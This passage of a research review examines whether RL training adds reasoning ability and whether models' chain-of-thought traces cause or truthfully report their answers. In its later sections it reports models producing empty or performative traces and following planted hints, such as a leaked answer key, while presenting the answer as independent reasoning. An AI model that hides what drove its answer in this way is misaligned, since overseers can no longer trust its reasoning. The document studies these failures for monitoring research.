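Measured by perplexity, the trained model's attempts were no less likely under the base model than the base model's own most typical attempts. But this test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens. In an attempt of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token that the base model had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. The test could therefore easily miss a new idea, though it can show that the two models write alike.

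### Gains that the average can hide

Chen and colleagues explain the fall in pass@256 as a kind of overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably near 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. Further training on this problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256. It can still make the model's attempts more alike, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems.

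Their own training run fits this account. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

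Some of the newly solved problems must have been solved by luck. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. After such a failure, it still has a 40% chance of solving the problem in a second set of 256 attempts, even with no further training, and the problem would then look newly solved.

Their intervention is harder to explain by luck. They trained the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, without giving it solutions from a teacher, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. Standard GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so they used a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which shifted probability from the failed attempts to other outputs.

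A milder version of this idea, which gives most weight to problems with no successes, produced the following results in percent:

| Test | pass@1, base → trained | pass@256, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 → 75.6 | 96.2 → 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 → 37.1 | 78.5 → 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 → 37.1 | 80.9 → 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 → 63.3 |

So reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 without narrowing the range of problems the model can solve. The evidence that it widens that range is weaker, since the 10-point gain on the AIME is three problems out of 30.

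### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger gain in pass@256. In each of three rounds, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked 20 to 43 problems that it had barely or never solved, and a teacher model wrote a careful solution to each. They trained the model to imitate these solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

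Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the starting versions had failed a total of 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable.

It is hard to say what reinforcement learning contributed. Cai and colleagues argue that the teacher makes the hardest problems occasionally solvable and that GRPO then makes these rare successes consistent. That is plausible, but they compare only the starting model, GRPO alone and the full method. They did not test training on the teacher's solutions without GRPO, so most of the improvement might come from the teacher, as it does in ordinary distillation. The two trained versions also used different selections of training problems.

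In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone raised pass@256 on all three tests, from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, and beat the curriculum on two of them. The model's low starting score weakens this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability without a teacher. Qwen3-8B began at 20.3% pass@1 on MATH-500, well below the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the older Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that many of its attempts reached the output limit before giving an answer, in which case training may have taught it to finish within the limit.

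The one-attempt scores are also uncertain. The main results list a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B after the curriculum, but the full curve for the same model shows 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divides each change in pass@1 into three parts to measure how much of a gain comes from finishing. Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

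Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Leaving reach aside, by Yang's formula, 18 points of the 24-point gain come from finishing (30% × 0.6) and 6 come from reliability (60% × 0.1).

He applied this to 20 trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from models that already wrote long traces, which Yue and colleagues had not studied closely. These are the average gains on physics problems, in percentage points, at the length limit that each model had in training:

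| Trained models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Average reach was 0.3 points, and on four sets of physics and mathematics problems it never exceeded 2.1 points. Some of the physics problems had been chosen because another model could sometimes solve them, which limits how much reach could appear. But reach was also at most 1.8 points on a harder set without this filter.

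Yang then examined 144 problems that only the trained model had solved. He gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them, and it solved 87. Chance or differences in how the answer was written explained most of the remaining 34. He read the other 23 cases without giving the model more attempts. Of the 144, he found five physics problems that the starting model got wrong in substance every time.

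He also looked for new steps in the trained model's solutions. For 26 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model identified the step that made the trained model's solution right. A search of the starting model's other attempts found that step for all 26 problems. For 17 of them, the step was stated in the starting model's wrong attempts but not carried through.

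This bears on the main contrary result, ProRL, which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On physics, its entire gain at that limit came from finishing more of its answers. On physics and MATH-500 together, it reliably solved three problems that its starting model had finished and got wrong eight times, and there were no problems where the reverse happened.

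The verdict on ProRL v2 depends partly on how Yang defines reach, though. He excludes any problem that the starting model never solves if it runs out of tokens in even one attempt. With those problems included, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. For three of the four models in the first row of the table, Yang took the excluded problems that the trained models had solved and retested the starting models on them with a longer token limit. The starting models solved 44%, but training may really have added the ability to solve some of the rest. Yang's result also doesn't refute ProRL's original claim, because he tested a different version with only eight attempts per problem.

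Giving a model outside help during training doesn't reliably extend its reach. Two recipes that put hints or partial solutions into the training prompts had the most reach on the harder physics set, but one used the other's problems, so the choice of problems may explain the result. In his own small experiment, Yang gave an 8-billion-parameter model a teacher's derivations during reinforcement learning. The model solved far more of the problems it had help with, but on new hard problems it scored 5 points below the model trained without help. That run had at most 60 updates, so it is weak evidence about a longer curriculum like Cai and colleagues'.

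### Random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might raise its scores. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training with random or wrong rewards still raised the scores of Qwen models. Yang lists such training among several methods that reproduce much of the usual gain. Another method on the list needs no training and only uses a better way of sampling from the base model.

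The result is puzzling, because a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. If the reward is a coin flip, every token leads to the same expected reward, so on average the reward makes no token more or less likely. A consistent gain must come from something else in the training, such as a bias in the algorithm that favours what the model already tends to write.

Later explanations point to the models and the scoring. When Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it appeared in any box in the text, the base model's scores rose on every test, so some of its apparent mistakes had been right answers in the wrong place. They suggest that part of the gain from very weak rewards comes from better presentation of answers. That can't fully explain the gain from rewards assigned by coin flip, which don't favour good presentation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026),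 cited in Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), attributes the effect to shortcuts through memorised answers. On either explanation, a higher score on a familiar test needn't mean better reasoning, even when the reward is correct.

### Looking inside the model

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes in how a model represents mistakes. They tested OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K at 13 points during reinforcement learning. They planted errors in early steps of correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals.

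A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen damaged solution above an undamaged one, so guessing would score 0.5. For errors made by adding 3, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, a range smaller than the score's uncertainty. Results for the other types of error were similar. As a check, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to distinguish early from late versions of the model. These probes scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the steps before it. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

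The finding is narrower than the paper's title. Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first version tested already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study could not detect any earlier change. In some layers the probes scored about 0.98 from the start, which left almost no room for the scores to rise. Probes also show only that information about an error is present, not whether the model uses it, so a model could get better at correcting errors it already represented without any change in the probe scores.

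Bangera and Gupta also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. A rise is what one would expect if the model had learned to solve new problems, so it doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there, as they say it does. The model solved only about three more of the 128 problems, which may be chance.

### More reliable reasoning can still be reasoning

Even if training only makes existing solutions more likely, the result may be genuine reasoning. A student might know a method but usually lose track halfway through. If she completes it nearly every time after practice, she has become better at reasoning without learning a new step. Yang's 17 cases, where the starting model's output stated the right step but did not carry it through, look much like this.

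A real gain in ability can also come with misleading traces. After Valmeekam and colleagues used GRPO on a model trained with swapped traces, it solved nearly every maze of the type it was trained on but never wrote a valid trace. Pass@k can't detect this because it counts only answers.

On long tasks, greater reliability becomes hard to distinguish from new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.4%. If training raises each step to 99%, the model succeeds about 60% of the time in a single attempt. The base model could already do each step most of the time, but for any practical purpose the trained model can do something new. This effect is unlikely to show up in tests that use short contest problems and a few hundred attempts.

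That is one reason these results may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026. The studies also cover open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, physics and programming problems with one final answer. Yue and colleagues' own training run had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns might produce new abilities.

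Model size may also matter. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any smaller model. But the 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when answers were checked more leniently, and Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with scale. Outsiders can't run the test on closed systems because it requires the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release. The small-model results are good evidence that a higher pass@1 alone doesn't show a new ability, but they don't establish a limit on what much larger training runs can teach.

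## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a trace by cutting the trace short, making the model answer at once, and comparing the result with the answer it gave after the full trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If a trace has ten sentences and the model already gives its final answer after two, the other eight probably did not produce it.

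Early answering tests only whether the model uses the written reasoning to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace can come before the answer without causing it. They also say that reasoning written after the answer was settled may still be faithful, so early answering is at best indirect evidence about faithfulness.

A cruder test removes the whole trace and counts how often a model still gives the same answer. This count has been used to compare models of different sizes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) criticises it and proposes a normalised version. As the title suggests, a strong model may give the same answer with and without a trace because it is right both times. The model doesn't need the trace for those questions, but it may still need one for questions it can't answer directly.

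A model forced to answer from part of its trace may do worse than it could, because it has seldom practised this. It may also score too high if it keeps reasoning in the answer section. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination*, found that models sometimes did this when they inserted the marker that ends a trace, and at greater length when more of the trace had been saved. A researcher can prevent the extra reasoning by allowing a single token for the answer and reading off the probability of each option.

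### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned early answering into a score that they could follow through training. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all T tokens. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average distance between the two:

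$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, here "this answer" and "any other answer". With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) ranges from 0, when two distributions are the same, to 1.

Suppose the probability of the final answer jumps from 10% to 90% at one point in the trace and is otherwise constant. The divergence is 0.53 before the jump and 0 after it, so the score depends on where the jump comes:

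| Point at which the probability jumps | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before the trace begins | 0 |
| After 10% of the trace | 0.05 |
| After 50% of the trace | 0.27 |
| After 90% of the trace | 0.48 |

A low CIR can mean that the model ignored its trace or that it needed only a short part of it. In the second row, the opening tenth of the trace made the answer nine times as likely, but the score is close to zero because the rest changed nothing. *CRoS* (2026) also reports that models can raise truncation scores by writing less informative traces, so a high CIR doesn't prove that the reasoning is good.

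The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can work out the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the trace wherever it appears and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 if not. If the question is 15% of 240, a reader who hasn't seen it can still get 36 from the trace "10% is 24, 5% is 12, add them", but not from "Find a tenth, halve it and add the two", which contains no numbers. The standard is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. When Yu and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1 mini, the results were nearly identical.

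### Forty puzzles

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, trained separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers, decoding a cipher or solving a small sudoku. Training started from a version of the model that could follow instructions but had no RLVR training. It used GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 examples per task, and traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

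CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and SR fell on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. The effect of training therefore varied across tasks. The model tended to keep writing informative traces on tasks where it had done so before training, with a rank correlation between initial and final scores of 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR.

Higher accuracy did not guarantee that answers depended more on the trace. The gain in accuracy on a task barely correlated with the change in CIR (0.17, not significant), though it did correlate with the change in SR (0.57). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

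Some of the trained model's traces contain almost no reasoning. The trace for one small sudoku repeats the rule that each row, column and block must contain the digits 1 to 4 and includes a statement that the model will deduce the missing numbers, but it contains no deductions. A Llama model trained in the same way wrote even less on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. Its trace shrank to the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder in the prompt's example of the required format.

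Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, models trained to write a trace scored an average of 5.3 percentage points lower than those trained without one. On the other tasks, models trained to write a trace scored 18 points higher. This makes the earlier results more convincing despite the weakness of CIR, because the two measures did identify tasks on which the trace was of little use.

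Results varied among the other models. Low scores were more common with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With the 7-billion-parameter version, some tasks still ended with a CIR near zero, but SR generally improved. All of these models are small, and each was trained on one kind of puzzle at a time. Most of the puzzles are very different from the mathematics and programming that developers usually train on.

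The researchers got a very different result on the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They print a trace from the end of this run as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Both shapes have an area of 4.5, so the answer is right. A model can therefore come to depend more on its traces while the steps in them are still wrong.

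### Why an outcome reward permits empty traces

If the model can compute the answer directly from the question, whatever it writes in between, then no token of the trace changes the chance of a right answer, so on average GRPO makes none of them more or less likely. GRPO still trains the answer tokens, so accuracy can rise while nothing in the reward keeps the trace from changing.

The effect on the trace then depends on side effects. Each update changes parameters that the model uses for both trace and answer, and some versions of GRPO divide by the length of each attempt, which favours short successful ones. This division isn't the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues got very similar traces when they repeated the training on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which leaves it out. In their examples, the sudoku trace was identical under both methods. The examples also matched on simple equations,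 where both methods produced proper working. For 91a + 101 = 2103, the model subtracted 101, divided 2002 by 91 and got 22.

The same lack of a signal can produce traces that are much too long. Once nothing a model writes will change its answer, further tokens neither raise nor lower the reward, unless the attempt nears its length limit or the reward includes a length penalty. An outcome reward therefore allows both a three-word trace for a puzzle and pages of deliberation over a question the model could have answered at once.

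Changing the training can reduce these problems. Yu and colleagues raised both measures either by training on a few worked traces before reinforcement learning or by adding another reward.

### Reading the answer before it appears in the trace

Large reasoning models sometimes keep deliberating after they have in effect settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call such traces performative in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions came from a corrected edition of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options.

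One study compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from a partial trace. The first made the model answer in a single token. The second used a probe trained on MMLU traces cut at random points. The probe combined the model's internal activity at all tokens so far and learned which tokens to give the most weight. The third showed only the text to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could name an option or decline.

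On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the reader could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference between the reader's rate and each of the other two. A difference near 0 means that the text became informative at the same pace as the model's internal activity.

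| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose traces remained fairly performative even on the hard questions. The reader was told to decline rather than guess too early, which inflates the MMLU figures somewhat. But it had the same instructions for both tests, so they don't explain the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

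Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces illustrate these figures. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe had over 90% confidence in option B from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line written in Python 2 syntax would output in Python 3. The probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the versions, and the answer in the trace and the probe's prediction both changed.

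### What a probe can and cannot show

As with Bangera and Gupta's probes, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, or that the model's choice is final. Some of the score might also come from the probe combining clues that the model has not yet combined.

To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on randomly assigned labels. It scored 28%, about what guessing would give, compared with 88% for the real probe. This is a weak check, because random labels contain nothing that would help a probe with new questions. The real probe also predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond, without further training, with an average accuracy of 68%. This is better evidence, because a probe that had only learned facts for MMLU should have failed there. The forced answers are stronger evidence still, because the model itself produces them.

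Even so, correctly predicting a model's answer early on doesn't show that the model had already decided. A student may have a strong hunch about a multiple-choice question and still work through it, ready to change her mind. If her work confirms the hunch, a probe of her brain would have predicted her answer from the start.

The words "wait" and "aha" offer some evidence on whether the model's deliberation is real. *Reasoning Theater* claims in its abstract that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. Its figures show a weaker link. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. The reader found 0.020 such moments per step in these traces and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096, a similar ratio. Given these rates and DeepSeek-R1's overall rate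 of 0.038, about one in seven of its backtracks and realisations came in traces where the probe stayed at 90% or more.

Phrases that signal reconsideration also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice as likely to produce one within ten steps of a 20% change in confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the shifts. Changing the ten-step window or the 20% threshold altered the results considerably.

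These results still bear on the dispute over DeepSeek's "aha moment". Kambhampati's group argued that a model has no internal state that a word like "aha" could express. The probe does track something inside the model that can change partway through a trace, as in the Python example, and expressions of doubt are more common when what it tracks is unsettled. But the connection is too loose for a reader to take any particular "wait" as a sign of a change inside the model.

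### Counting performative steps

It is hard to say how much of a typical trace is performative. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this step by step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven tests. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its activity at an intermediate layer to show what the model would write if the computation stopped there. At each step they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% and whether it had already appeared in the trace.

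The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the 168,302 mismatches detected, 58.0% were steps in which the probability hardly moved. Li, Yang and colleagues call these confabulated steps and take them to be text that the model wrote after it had committed to an answer. But a probability can also be stable because it is stuck at a low value. By their count, about 85% of the confabulated steps were in traces where the internal signal did not run two or more steps ahead of the text. The 58% therefore can't be read as the share of mismatches that came after the model had committed to an answer.

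Their interventions are more informative. Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no change, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Some of that difference might arise because confabulated steps come later, after the model has done more of the useful work. Still, both results suggest that the models did not need much of this text.

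It is less clear that training for reasoning makes the problem worse. Li, Yang and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. After this training, agreement between the internal signal and the text fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 at 14 billion and hardly changed at 7 billion. A single test accounted for most of the drop at 32 billion.

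### Dependence and difficulty

The difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond suggests that a model depends on its trace when it can't answer without one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, in percent:

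| Test | Normal accuracy | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

On GSM8K, the model usually continued as if the error were not there. The comparison with the other tests isn't quite fair, because the planted errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other tests were verbal, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. Jia and Mu therefore also tried verbal errors on GSM8K, which misled the model 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, which misled it 64.5% of the time.

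They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error, attributing 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to type. That seems too strong. Verbal errors in the same arithmetic problems misled the model no more than about 24% of the time, so the type of error made a large difference on that task. But difficulty also has an effect when the type is constant. Across MMLU subjects, the rate at which errors misled the model ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

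Difficulty depends on the model, since a large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose with every increase in size among DeepSeek's models, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. The larger models' activity contained the answer earlier. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much a frontier model depends on its trace for a given question, although people also give frontier models harder questions.

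A model that follows a planted error has not necessarily needed the trace, because a model that is unsure is also easier to mislead. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, separate being influenced by a trace from needing it. They studied models that look at a photograph, write an assessment and then score its quality, trained with rewards for agreeing with people's ratings. They replaced the written assessment either with one for a different image or with meaningless filler of the same length. The table shows the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings of the image it was actually looking at:

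| Model | Own trace | Another image's trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

All of the models scored about as well when filler replaced the trace, so none of them needed it. But before reinforcement learning, a wrong trace from another image almost completely overrode the image being scored, and the scores followed the other image's ratings. After training, a wrong trace had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter models but still strongly affected the 32-billion-parameter model.

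Training improved the traces. When the untrained 7B model scored images using traces from the model rewarded for accurate scores, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model hardly used these improvements, since it did nearly as well with the untrained model's traces as with its own. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model relied more on its own traces, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 without them.

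Written steps matter least for judging a photograph, because everything the model needs is in the image, and most for long calculations. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down some intermediate results when a task takes more sequential steps than fit within that limit. This fits the arithmetic experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, in which small models needed usable steps mainly for the longer problems. Yu and colleagues' puzzles seem to lie in between, since the traces helped on some tasks but not on others.

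Li, Yang and colleagues found what appears to be a contrary result, that traces raised accuracy most on tests where the internal signal and the text agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). Most of that correlation came from ProsQA, a planning test in which the model has to find a path through a network of facts, and a rank correlation was weaker and not significant. But their measure tracks when the model reaches its answer, which is weak evidence of whether the answer depends on the trace. On a planning problem, a model may need to write out the first links before it can find the path, and then have the answer several steps before stating it.

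### Settled answers and later checks

Even when a task needs written steps, the model may need only the early ones. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 tokens of its traces and looked for the point after which the answer never changed. About two-thirds of the text came after that point in traces that ended in a right answer, and 59% in traces that ended in a wrong one, so the model also checked wrong answers at length without correcting them. When the model wrote "the answer is" followed by its final answer, it would usually have given the same answer much earlier if forced.

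This later text can still be useful. Researchers can identify the point at which an answer became fixed only after the trace has ended, and a check that finds no error looks the same as one that could not have found any. Suppose a model has the right answer to 900 of 1,000 questions a third of the way through, and its later checks halve the number of errors from 100 to 50. A truncation test would still class the last two-thirds of the trace as performative in the 950 cases where the answer did not change.

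Stopping a model early gives a rough estimate of how much the later text improves accuracy. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe was sufficiently confident, and took the probe's choice as the answer. This cut tokens by 68% on MMLU with a 95% confidence threshold, and by half on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. Some of the loss may come from the probe's own errors, so these figures don't isolate how much checking helps. But they suggest that on questions like these, most of the text after the probe becomes confident adds little to accuracy.

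## Whether the written steps report what produced the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model in which many pieces of internal activity match a recognisable idea, and followed how those pieces affect one another. The model works along two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum and arrives at "near 92". The other uses a memorised table for last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95 without carrying the 1.

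The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The same two paths had produced the answer in this conversation too, so the explanation describes a valid method but not the one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

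However, the model wrote this explanation after its answer, and Kambhampati's group doesn't count such explanations as traces. If the model had written the same lines first, it might really have added by carrying. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successes. To find out whether traces written before the answer also misreport how the model reached it, researchers need cases in which they already know what decided the answer.

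### Hints planted in the question

A researcher can create such a case by adding a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model now chooses that option, and rarely did so without the hint, the hint probably caused that choice. The researcher can then check whether the model mentions the hint in its trace.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The hint was a wrong answer in the metadata around the question. Another language model judged whether the traces referred to or relied on this answer.

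All eleven models followed the hint more often than chance would explain, and many of their traces presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracting how often it chose the same option with no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. Models that followed hints more often were not consistently more likely to leave them unacknowledged. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but left about an average share of them unacknowledged, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and left the largest share unacknowledged.

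A larger experiment shows how much such figures depend on the hint and the judge. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. He found 10,276 cases in which a text hint had apparently changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. These are the percentages of traces that passed:

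| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The gap is widest in the professor row. The word search passed any trace that mentioned what the professor believed. Sonnet was stricter, and presumably failed traces that mentioned the professor but then justified the answer as if on its merits.

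The rates also differed greatly between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. They may be somewhat too low, because Young compared one attempt with the hint to one without it. Some of the answers would have changed between attempts even without the hint, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't leaving out a cause of the change.

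Young took his six kinds of hint from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. He reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Both models have since been replaced, and the two tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave very different results, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models acknowledge hints.

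All these hints point to wrong answers, so a trace that supports one must contain a mistake. If a hint points to the right answer, the trace could be sound. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unacknowledged helpful hints may be more worrying, since nothing in the argument would look wrong. But the model may have solved many of those puzzles without using the hint, in which case the trace didn't omit anything that affected the answer.

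### What outcome rewards do to disclosure

If using a hint leads to the right answer, training with an outcome reward will favour using it, but mentioning the hint, for example by writing "I took this from the metadata", does not directly increase the reward.

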